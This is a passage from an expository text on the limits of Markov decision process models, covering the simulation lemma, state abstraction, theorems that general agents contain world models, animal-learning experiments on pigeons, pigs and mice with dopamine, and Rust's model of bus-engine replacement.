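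For tasks like that, convergence is still a sensible standard. Once policy iteration has found the best policy for the recycling robot, further learning would only reduce the robot's reward. If it kept choosing a tenth of its actions at random to explore, its value from a high battery would be 17.92 instead of 18.35. This small loss brings no benefit if the battery can't age and the staff can't switch to mugs. If either could happen, the modeller has to compare it with the likely loss from missing the change.

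The two standards also conflict less than they seem to. The robot that keeps a belief about whether the office is busy follows a fixed policy, which a designer could compute once, but its behaviour still changes within two searches when the office goes quiet. An agent can stop learning its policy and still adapt, as long as its state can represent the changes it meets.

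## Estimating what a failed assumption costs

Real agents rarely satisfy all the assumptions of an MDP exactly, so a modeller needs to know how much a particular failure matters. A failed assumption can lead to a wrong predicted value, a wrong recommended action, or a false conclusion from a theorem that relies on it. Any one of these errors can occur without the others.

The recycling robot's ageing battery made the predicted value 2.60 too high but didn't change the best policy. The worn docking arm had a similar effect as long as the penalty for a rescue was small.

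A model can also lead to the wrong action while predicting that action's value correctly. If a search from a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.9, not 0.6 as the model assumes, a robot that follows the model recharges when its battery is low. The model predicts the value of recharging correctly, because this robot never searches from a low battery. But searching would be worth 0.10 more than recharging.

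Finally, suppose each search has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot. This lowers the value by less than 0.001 and doesn't change the best policy. But a theorem that assumes the robot can always return to a high battery level no longer applies.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the error in the predicted value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. Let P be the true transition function and P̂ the model's. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between P and P̂ is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to the same set of next states. Suppose also that the model has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

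Take any fixed policy, and let V be its true value and V̂ its value in the model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s) (V(s′) − V̂(s′)) + γ Σ (P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)) V̂(s′),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ when the agent follows the policy. Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first term is at most γΔ, because it averages such gaps. The second term comes from misplaced probability. At most ε of the probability is in the wrong place, and no two values differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). Therefore Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), which gives

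Δ ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr found the smallest bound that holds in every case. With correct rewards it is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Smallest valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

When γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces up to 1% of the probability at each step, the simulation lemma's error bound rules out almost nothing. Its proof adds another 1% at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the model's predicted distribution and the true one, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps.

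Even the better bound allows a loss of half the value, and two simple processes can differ by that much. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that earns 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that earns 0. Since no analysis can improve on this worst case, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) tries to improve the objective used to train the model.

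The bound also limits how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong model. The truly optimal policy's value in the model is at most Δ below its true value. The policy that is optimal in the model has at least as high a value there, and its true value is at most Δ below its value in the model. So the agent loses at most 2Δ compared with following the truly optimal policy.

The bound can hold even if the true process isn't an MDP, because the rules drift or the history matters. It holds as long as, after every history, the true probabilities stay within ε of the model's and the expected rewards match. The bound is harder to apply when the environment depends on the agent's policy, because an ε measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

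### Why the real error is often smaller

The aged battery's charge stays high after a search with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, so ε is 0.2. With rewards of up to 2, the simulation lemma bounds the error at 36, and the smallest valid bound is 12.9. The actual error was 2.60.

It was so small partly because the misplaced probability moved between a high and a low battery, whose values differ by only 1.83, rather than between the best and worst conceivable states. The error also affected only searches that started with a high battery. Its exact effect is the discounted number of those searches (7.87) times γ (0.9), the misplaced probability (0.2) and the difference in value (1.83), which comes to 2.60, allowing for rounding.

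*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Even large errors in states the policy never visits there don't affect the bound.

The error is large when a small mistake puts the agent in a much worse state that it can't recover from. Suppose the robot has no battery limit but works near a staircase. Each search earns 2 but has a 2% chance of ending in a fall that destroys the robot, which the model leaves out. Waiting is safe and earns 1.

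| γ | Predicted value of always searching | True value | Value of always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 16.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 67.1 | 100 |

With γ = 0.9, the model overestimates the value of searching, but searching is still the right choice. With γ = 0.99, the same omission makes the robot choose searching and lose a third of the value it could have obtained. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted value also makes such errors more likely to matter, because it favours policies whose value the model overestimates.

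### Merging states that are only roughly alike

Similar bounds apply when a modeller merges states to make a problem smaller. In many environments no two states are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves guarantees for four ways of merging states that are nearly identical. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that exact merging often requires solving the original problem first, which defeats the purpose, and that approximate merging lets the modeller adjust how similar two states have to be.

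Suppose all the states in a group have the same rewards, and the merged model's probabilities of moving to each group are within ε of the true ones for every state. The argument for the simulation lemma then applies to groups instead of states, so the merged model's best policy has a value at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² below that of the best policy on the full states.

The modeller can also merge states by value, which relaxes Majeed and Hutter's condition for Q-learning. Suppose the optimal value of each action differs by at most ε between merged states. Merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step and carries over γ times the error from the next step, so the merged model's values are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). Choosing actions by these values can cost twice that at every step, for a total loss of at most

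2ε / (1 − γ)².

This bound can be very loose. If we merge the robot's high and low battery states and let it recharge in both, the largest difference in an action's value between the two states is 2.83, for searching. The bound is then 565, though no policy can earn more than 20. Searching all the time, the best policy for the robot with the broken gauge, earns 1.62 less than the optimal policy when the battery starts high and 3.42 less when it starts low. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that very similar states are safe to merge than for showing that others aren't.

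### What a general agent's choices reveal

Theorems about MDPs also appear in arguments about real agents. For example, in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices reveal its environment's transition function if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They conclude that a general agent must learn a model of the world, and that we could extract this model to check whether the agent's plans are safe.

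A goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the charger, then have a high battery at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem covers deterministic agents that observe the full state. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

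√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 21 and 0.01 for goals of depth 2,001.

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that a search drains the recycling robot's high battery, which is actually 0.1. We give the robot a goal with two ways to achieve it. It can wait at the first step and then make ten searches from a high battery, of which at most k drain it. Or it can search at the first step and then make ten such searches, of which more than k drain it. For k = 0, the first way succeeds with probability 0.35 and the second with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent starts by searching. For k = 1, the first way succeeds with probability 0.74, so the agent starts by waiting. It switches at k = 1, or one search out of ten, which gives the estimate 0.1.

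This works only if the robot can keep returning to a high battery to make its next search. Richens and colleagues prove that it can by showing that every state is connected to the target by actions that each have some chance of bringing the agent closer. If one attempt fails, the agent tries again from wherever it is, and with unlimited attempts it succeeds with probability 1. Only the ten searches themselves can then fail, so the number of successful searches follows a binomial distribution. This also requires fixed rules, because all ten searches must have the same probability of success.

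The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents don't have one failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any suboptimal deterministic policy that ignores history, and any failure rate below 1, there is a deep enough goal at which the policy does worse than that rate. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that is 95% as good as an optimal agent at each subgoal may be only 0.6% as good at completing a hundred in a row.

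This weakens the claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, because few agents will keep the same failure rate as the goals get longer. It doesn't contradict the original theorem, which concerns a fixed depth.

Richens and colleagues can reply that their proof uses only a small set of goals. They also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank at about the rate in the theorem.

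Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. In their tests at a depth of 100, this bounded the error at 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. In a maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at uncertified ones. The certificate requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known test environment than to discovering unknown rules. It still requires that the agent can reach every state.

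### When the state is hidden

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to POMDPs and, when δ is below one half, to agents that choose at random. If every state can be reached from every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any of them, even if it sees nothing. It can therefore complete the ten searches this way, and needs knowledge only for the first step, when it chooses which bet to take.

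Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it holds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. The optimality of moving at random also depends on the goals having no deadline.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets about observations and reaches a weaker conclusion. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so we can't in general infer the hidden transition probabilities from good performance. If the bets are varied enough, we can infer the agent's predictions of what it will observe. For the robot with the broken gauge, the chance that a search passes without a flat battery is never below 60%, so at even odds the robot should always bet that it will. If we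 instead offer a choice between that bet and a lottery that wins 95% of the time, the robot should choose the bet when the battery is fresh, at 100%, and after one uneventful search, at 96%. After two, the chance is 93.8% and it should choose the lottery.

Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory. If it treats two histories alike when they call for opposite, confident bets, it must do badly after at least one of them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also focuses on what an agent retains from its history rather than how it responds to tasks.

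### When there is no way back

The original proof fails when some actions are irreversible. Suppose a flat battery destroys the robot, and a search from a low battery has a 0.4 probability of causing this. To estimate that probability, we again offer bets on ten searches. "No destruction" succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.0060. "At least one" succeeds with probability 0.0040, because the robot must complete all ten searches and so can only be destroyed on the tenth. For larger k, "more than k" is impossible, so the robot never switches and the procedure estimates the probability as 0. Deeper goals don't improve the estimate, and it would be the same for any true probability below one half.

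The robot may still know the right probability, and a different bet can reveal it. If we let the robot bet on either surviving the next search or winning a lottery, a robot that knows its chances will switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning passes 60%. The robot doesn't have to return to the low-battery state for this bet. Nayebi's results for hidden states assume that the agent is good at such bets, but not that every state can be reached again.

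A very small chance of destruction matters less. If it is one in a million per search, ten trials go almost exactly as the theorem assumes. Only the guarantee of unlimited accuracy fails, because the robot won't survive unlimited trials. Conversely, an environment can satisfy the assumption and still be irreversible in practice. If the robot is shut in a room whose door opens once in ten years on average, it will get out with probability 1, but the theorem doesn't account for how long that takes.

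Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could explain why animals learned models of the world, since an animal that might not survive a failed attempt has to succeed the first time. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true in an environment where the animal can die.

Irreversibility also makes it harder to become competent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour. The paper instead studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar states. Under standard assumptions, the agent's average loss per step and the share of steps at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, even if some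 mistakes are permanent.

A low average risk isn't enough when one failure is final. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe from the total chance. Suppose a robot's chance of destroying itself is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Over 1,000 steps these chances average only 0.65%, but the robot's probability of surviving them all is 1/1,001.

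## Judging the model for animals

Laboratory animals are a good test of the MDP because the experimenter builds their environment. A computer controls when a light comes on and food arrives, so the experimenter knows the rules exactly, but doesn't know which states the animal distinguishes, which actions it can choose between, or how much the food is worth to it.

### Trained animals that drift back to instinct

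*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes training failures at the Brelands' business, which trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by rewarding them with food, and the method usually worked.

One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. With one coin, it was slow to let go but managed. With two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food.

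Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did this eagerly at first. After weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day.

Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. At least a fifth of them began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. The chickens rarely did this until the capsules started rolling down the slide towards them.

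Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift", because each animal's behaviour drifted towards the way its species gets food in the wild. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their prey, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects.

In an MDP of the pig's task, carrying the coin straight to the bank brings food sooner and takes less effort than rooting at it. A modeller could try to explain the rooting by adding a reward for it. But food is worth more to a hungry pig, so hunger should make it root less. When Breland and Breland made the pig hungrier, it rooted more. To fit this result, the added reward would have to grow with hunger faster than the value of food does.

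These are trainers' reports of selected cases, without control groups. The failures were large and recurred in many animals, so they need an explanation, but the reports don't establish one. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested one modelled on natural selection, in which a situation produces certain behaviours before any reward arrives and reward then eliminates some of them. If so, an animal doesn't start with a neutral list of actions, though a newly built recycling robot might.

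### Pecking that forfeits food

Experiments on pigeons show a similar conflict under more controlled conditions. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, even though the food comes whether or not they peck. In 1969, Williams and Williams changed this procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial, which made never pecking the best policy.

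Most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a lot of food. Only one bird collected more than 90% of the available rewards (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*). Later experiments with rats and rabbits had similar results.

Williams and Williams then added a second key that lit up at the same time as the first but was harmless to peck. The pigeons mostly pecked the harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched to the key that was now harmless. They seemed able to learn which key to peck, but not to hold back from pecking altogether.

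Another of the experiments is evidence against the idea that pigeons simply enjoy pecking. It included a harmless key that stayed lit all the time. Pigeons pecked this key when it was the only one, but it didn't draw their pecks away from the key that cancelled the food. A pigeon that got a fixed reward from pecking could have pecked the harmless key and kept its food.

The size of the effect is in dispute. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria and colleagues report that cancelling the food nearly eliminated pecking, to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. They argued that the remaining pecks were no more than would occur if food stopped following the light altogether. In *Autoshaping* (1974), Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman had compared these conditions using three key colours. Pecking one colour produced food, pecking another cancelled it, and no food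 followed the third. The pigeons generally pecked the food-cancelling colour less than the first but more than the third. Persistent pecking therefore seems to be real, but its strength varies between experiments and between birds.

Listing pecking as a single action may also be a mistake. Schwartz and Williams found that rewarding pecks changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones (*Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, 1972). They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that the arrival of food increases them directly. Under Sutton and Barto's rule of control, short pecks would then be part of the pigeon's environment, as its muscles are.

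### Innate responses that compete with learned choice

In 2006, Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw proposed that two systems compete to control behaviour. The instrumental system learns which actions bring reward. The Pavlovian system produces an innate action, such as pecking, in response to anything that predicts food, even if the animal loses the food as a result. They illustrated this with the 1969 experiment.

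Lesaint and colleagues developed a related model and applied it to more of the pigeon experiments. Their simulated pigeon gives each action a score,

(1 − ω) A(s, a) + ω V(f),

and is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the value of the best available action. V(f) is the learned value of the object the action is directed at, such as the light. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the Pavlovian system. Holding back from a peck gets no V(f) term.

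A simplified version shows why the pecking persists. Suppose the food is worth 1. Holding back earns the food and pecking loses it, so A is 0 for holding back and −1 for pecking. If the pigeon pecks on a share p of the trials, food follows the light on the rest, and we can let the light's value settle at 1 − p. Holding back then scores 0, and pecking scores

−(1 − ω) + ω(1 − p).

A pigeon that nearly always takes the action with the higher score will settle where the two scores are equal, pecking on a fraction p = 2 − 1/ω of trials. If ω = 2/3, it pecks on half the trials and loses half its food. If ω is 1/2 or less, it stops pecking. Each time the pigeon holds back, it gets food, which makes the light more attractive and the next peck more likely.

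This depends on the Pavlovian system storing one value for the light instead of separate values for pecking and holding back. Lesaint and colleagues point out that if both systems used ordinary MDP algorithms, both would eventually learn the best policy, and the pigeon would stop pecking.

They attribute the conflicting results of 1969 and 2006 to differences between the birds, with a high ω for most of the earlier pigeons and a low ω for the later ones. This is possible, but they tuned the parameters by hand and used the same MDP for both experiments, although the procedures differed. In 2006, for instance, the light stayed on for a fixed time even if the pigeon pecked. A stronger test would estimate a bird's ω in one task and use it to predict the same bird's behaviour in another.

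The two-system account still describes the experiment as an MDP, with the same states, food and effect of a peck. But the pigeon's policy no longer follows from its rewards and what it has learned about their causes alone. To predict the policy, we also need to know ω and the innate responses of the species. An observer who assumed that the pigeon could freely select its actions would wrongly conclude that it prefers pecking to eating.

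Langlois and Everitt's modified-action MDP can represent the same behaviour by having the pigeon choose to hold back but sometimes peck anyway. The probability of such a peck, however, would have to depend on what the pigeon has learned about the light.

Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two systems normally help each other, since food in nature rarely disappears because an animal approaches it. They also cite an experiment in which chicks failed to learn to run away from visible food in order to get it. Many people find it similarly hard to learn to hold still for a reward.

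### When the chance of reward depends on past choices

Pigeons also often work on variable-interval schedules. A computer makes food available at a key after a random delay, and the food stays available until the pigeon pecks. The longer the pigeon has stayed away from the key, the more likely its next peck is to produce food. The key looks the same throughout, so the pigeon's observation is not a Markov state.

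When pigeons choose between two such keys, their behaviour roughly follows psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law. Under this law, each key's share of the pecks equals its share of the rewards, so a peck yields the same average reward at either key. A learner with only one state tends towards the same result because it shifts to the key that yields more reward per peck, which lowers that key's yield until the two are equal. In Bell and colleagues' terms, matching is a ratifiable policy.

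Whether matching is also a good policy depends on the schedules. Suppose the pigeon has no memory and chooses between the keys at random, with fixed probabilities. At each step, an empty key gets food with probability 0.2 if it is key A and 0.1 if it is key B. Matching then means choosing A 69% of the time. This is also the best a pigeon without memory can do, and it yields an average of 0.265 food rewards per step. In this case, we can't tell from matching whether the pigeon is equalising the payoffs or maximising its total reward.

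The two come apart if we replace key B with a key that pays 0.2 for every peck:

| Policy | Share of pecks on key A | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100% | 0.200 |
| Best policy without memory | 31% | 0.276 |
| Peck key A at every fourth step | 25% | 0.298 |

Matching now means always pecking A, because A yields 0.2 per peck even when the pigeon pecks nothing else. The best policy without memory pecks A less than a third of the time, although a peck at A then yields 0.447, more than twice as much as a peck at the other key. A pigeon that remembers how long ago it last pecked A can do even better.

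Friedrich, Urbanczik and Senn (2011), in *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning*, simulated a similar choice, in which an emptied target refilled within 12 steps. A standard learner with a single state estimated the rewards correctly, but the more it relied on its estimates, the less reward it got, so it did best by choosing at random. When its state included its choices and rewards from the last 12 steps, it learned a much better policy, which was to leave the target alone for 8 steps after each reward and then try it often until it got another.

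Friedrich and colleagues also simulated a network of neurons that adjusted its choice probabilities directly, without estimating values. The network had no memory of past choices, but it came close to the best policy possible without memory and departed strongly from matching. Friedrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats on a similar task also departed from matching in a way that favoured total reward. Those rats therefore can't simply have been following the payoff per choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether they remembered their choices or adjusted their policy directly, as the network did.

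An animal may not need much memory to use a state that holds 12 past steps. Each step has three possible results (the steady target, the other target with a reward, or the other target without one), so there are up to 531,441 histories. But the animal could manage with two numbers, the time since the other target last gave a reward and the time since the animal last tried it.

Adding too little memory can make learning unstable. In another simulation by Friedrich and colleagues, a dog starts at position 1 on a track and gets a reward for returning home to position 0 only if it has been to position 3. The dog knew only its present and previous positions. It learned the correct route, on which arriving at position 1 from position 2 usually meant that a reward was one step away. When it occasionally turned back early at position 2, it reached the same state and credited the short cut, which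 earned nothing. In time it usually took the short cut, its performance collapsed, and the cycle began again.

### What dopamine reveals about the animal's state

Recordings from the brain give more direct evidence about an animal's states. Temporal-difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning, corrects its value estimates using a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

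which is positive when things turn out better than expected. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques behaved like this error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, put the share at 55 to 80% of those recorded. The neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and less when an expected one failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward made no difference. Since δ depends on V, and V depends on the state, these responses can help to show which states the animal uses.

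*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment of this kind on mice. An odour signalled a drink that would arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always came in one task, but failed to come on 10% of trials in the other. A mouse still waiting near the end of the interval can be sure in the first task that the drink is about to arrive, but in the second it has growing reason to think that none is coming. For example, if there are nine equally likely arrival times, the probability that the trial has no drink rises from 10% at the start to 50% just before the last of them.

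In the two tasks, dopamine responses to the drink changed in opposite directions as the drink came later. Temporal-difference learning reproduced this pattern when it used belief states. The published version of *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* also describes causal evidence from an experiment in which researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The dopamine pattern in the second task then resembled the pattern in the first, as if the mice no longer allowed for trials without a drink.

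This doesn't show that mice calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule, which would require them to know the rules of the task. Hennig and colleagues trained networks of 50 artificial neurons only to predict future reward from the odours and drinks. The networks' prediction errors became nearly identical to those of the belief model. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the 25 belief probabilities they could recover from the networks' activity:

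| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drink always comes | 47% | 69% |
| Drink fails to come on 10% of trials | 50% | 76% |

Smaller networks could also do the tasks, but their activity resembled beliefs less closely. An animal could therefore produce the observed dopamine responses with a learned summary of its history that contains only part of the belief state. This difference may not matter to a modeller who only wants to predict reward learning.

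### How animals represent time

The belief model has a separate state for every fifth of a second. Namboodiri (2021), in *What is the state space of the world for real animals?*, argues that such assumptions about how animals represent time have problematic implications. For example, a chain of states used to time the interval after an odour has to start when the odour appears, but before training the animal has no reason to time that odour rather than any other sound or smell.

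Animals also time long intervals less precisely than short ones. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* explains that the spread of their responses grows roughly in proportion to the interval. If an animal is typically off by 2 seconds when it times 10 seconds, it will be off by about 20 when it times 100. Steps of a fifth of a second are far too fine for the longer interval.

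Namboodiri proposes a Markov renewal process in continuous time instead. It represents moves between states and the random time each move takes, much like a semi-Markov decision process without actions. An animal would need only one state for "waiting for the drink" and some knowledge of how long the wait usually lasts.

Jeong and colleagues, including Namboodiri, went further in 2022 and proposed that dopamine conveys information about the causes of a reward rather than an error in predicting its value. In their account, an animal looks back from a reward to learn which events tend to come before it. Suppose a tone plays in 5% of all ten-second periods but in 90% of those just before food. The tone then precedes food far more often than it would by chance, and the animal can learn this without assigning a value to every moment between the tone and the food.

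The speed of learning also challenges the usual models. In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) measures this speed by how few rewards an animal needs before it starts responding to a signal. He reports that it is almost proportional to the signal's informativeness, which is the rate of reward during the signal divided by the overall rate. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel reached a similar conclusion in 2010.

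Suppose a tone lasts 10 seconds and ends with food. If food comes once a minute, the informativeness is 6. If it comes every ten minutes, the informativeness is 60, so the animal should need only a tenth as many rewards to learn. An animal that needs 40 rewards at the faster pace would need 4 at the slower one. Learning would take 40 minutes either way, and the extra trials would bring no benefit. A temporal-difference learner with a fixed step size doesn't predict this exact trade-off. The trade-off is easier to explain if the animal looks back from the reward, because a tone just before food is a more striking coincidence when both are rare.

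Gallistel also objects to dividing time into trials. In one experiment, rats received electric shocks at random moments, on average 0.26 per minute. The standard model of the time treated each two-minute period as a trial, and about 40% of these trials contained a shock. If we use one-second trials instead, only about 0.4% contain one, and the association the model predicts almost disappears. The shock rate stays the same however finely we divide the time.

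This is a strong objection to models that learn a probability per trial, but a weaker one to MDPs. The value in an MDP is a sum over steps, so if the modeller adjusts γ to the length of the step, the larger number of steps makes up for the smaller chance of a shock in each. It is harder to explain how an animal could learn from thousands of steps in which nothing happens. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* adds that models based on trials or states predict the strength of an association but don't specify how strength turns into behaviour. They can therefore predict only which of two animals will respond more, not how much.

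Defenders of temporal-difference learning reply that the learning rule can stay if the state becomes richer. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model that spreads belief over sets of equivalent states and uses many small learners, each with its own discount factor. The model's prediction errors match dopamine recordings from standard experiments. The networks that Hennig and colleagues trained also support this reply. They developed an internal record of the time since the odour without being given a list of states, although they still received their observations in steps of a fifth of a second.

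Other repairs change the values the model assigns to states. Dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest temporal-difference model doesn't predict. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the model predicts this rise if value increases steeply enough near the goal. Other researchers have proposed that different dopamine neurons use different value functions.

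Some findings are harder to explain with an error that measures only value. Dopamine also contributes to learning that one event follows another when neither brings a reward, a case in which such an error would be zero. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or to abandon it. A modeller who can choose new states after seeing the data can fit almost any result, so the most convincing evidence for a richer state comes from experiments that could have contradicted it, such as the one in which researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex.

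### Hunger as part of the state

Animals respond partly to conditions inside their own bodies. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* models how animals learn sequences of actions, and gives each state of the environment a fixed reward value set by the animal's genes. If those states don't include hunger, the reward function seems to change as a rat eats during a session, because each pellet is worth less to the rat than the last. Including hunger in the state keeps the reward function fixed.

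Adding hunger to the state can correct predictions about choice. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.2 to a full one, and a drink is always worth 0.5. If the rat is hungry half the time, the average pellet is worth 0.6, so a model without hunger predicts that the rat will always choose pellets. A model with hunger in the state predicts that the rat will switch to the drink when it is full.

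Dopamine responses suggest that animals take their present condition into account. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which devaluing a reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. An agent that relied only on a stored value would have needed to experience the devalued reward before its response changed.

A modeller can include hunger in two ways. The first is to count only survival and offspring as rewards, so that hunger matters only because of what happens later. The recycling robot's low battery is treated this way, since recharging always earns 0. The second is to give a hungry animal an immediate reward for eating. Ordinary food may have a similar value in both models, but a sweet drink with no calories has no value in the first and may have some in the second.

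Hidden bodily states also help explain behaviour when there is no task. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) discusses models in which an animal switches between units of behaviour, such as walking and sniffing, with probabilities that depend on the current unit. Early models of this kind fitted poorly. Newer ones describe worms, young zebrafish and mice accurately because they include hidden states, such as hunger, that change these probabilities. Vastola and Rajan conclude that modellers should enlarge the state when behaviour doesn't look Markov.

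Adding enough history can always make behaviour Markov, so the Markov property is informative here only because a few hidden states were enough. A model of mice in an open area used five, including grooming, local investigation and social engagement. Researchers infer such states from the same behaviour that the states are supposed to explain, but in the mice they also found matching activity in the prefrontal cortex. These models are Markov chains, with no actions or rewards, so their success supports the Markov property but doesn't show that the animals maximise anything.

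Hunger can also affect innate responses. If the food in the pigeon example is worth h instead of 1, a peck loses the pigeon h times as much value, but the light also becomes h times as attractive. The two scores are still equal at p = 2 − 1/ω, so a hungrier pigeon keeps losing the same share of its food. This may partly explain why hunger didn't correct the behavior of Breland and Breland's pigs, though it doesn't by itself explain why the behavior got worse.

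## Judging the model for humans

People can follow instructions and explain their choices, which gives a modeller evidence that pigeons can't provide. But people also bring their own ideas about a task, which may differ from the experimenter's.

### A manager who replaced bus engines

One of the best-known MDP models of a real person describes Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one, a choice much like those in Bellman's machine-repair problem. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) tested whether his decisions fitted an optimal policy, using 8,156 monthly records from 104 buses, which included 60 replacements.

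Rust could observe part of the state, the mileage since the last engine replacement, which he divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month, a bus bought in 1975 stays in the same interval with probability 0.39, moves up one with probability 0.60 and moves up two with probability 0.01. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to 0. The reward is minus the company's cost, including the goodwill it loses when a bus breaks down.

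If mileage were the whole state, the best policy would be to replace each engine when it reached some fixed mileage. In the company's full records, however, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust thought it inconsistent to derive an optimal policy and then explain this spread by assuming that the manager randomly departs from it. He instead added two numbers to the state, e₀ and e₁, which Zurcher knows and the statistician doesn't. For example, a failed part lowers e₀ and makes keeping the engine less attractive, while full service bays lower e₁ and make replacement less attractive.

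Let c(x) be the extra monthly cost of running an engine with mileage x instead of a new one, and R the cost of a replacement. The values of the two actions are then

- keep: v₀(x) + e₀, where v₀(x) = −c(x) + γ × (expected value of the next state)
- replace: v₁(x) + e₁, where v₁(x) = −R + γ × (expected value of the next state, starting from a new engine).

With a standard assumption about how e₀ and e₁ vary, the probability that Zurcher replaces an engine with mileage x is

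exp(v₁(x)) / (exp(v₀(x)) + exp(v₁(x))).

This formula also depends on an independence assumption, which Rust writes as

P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = q(e′ | x′) P(x′ | x, a).

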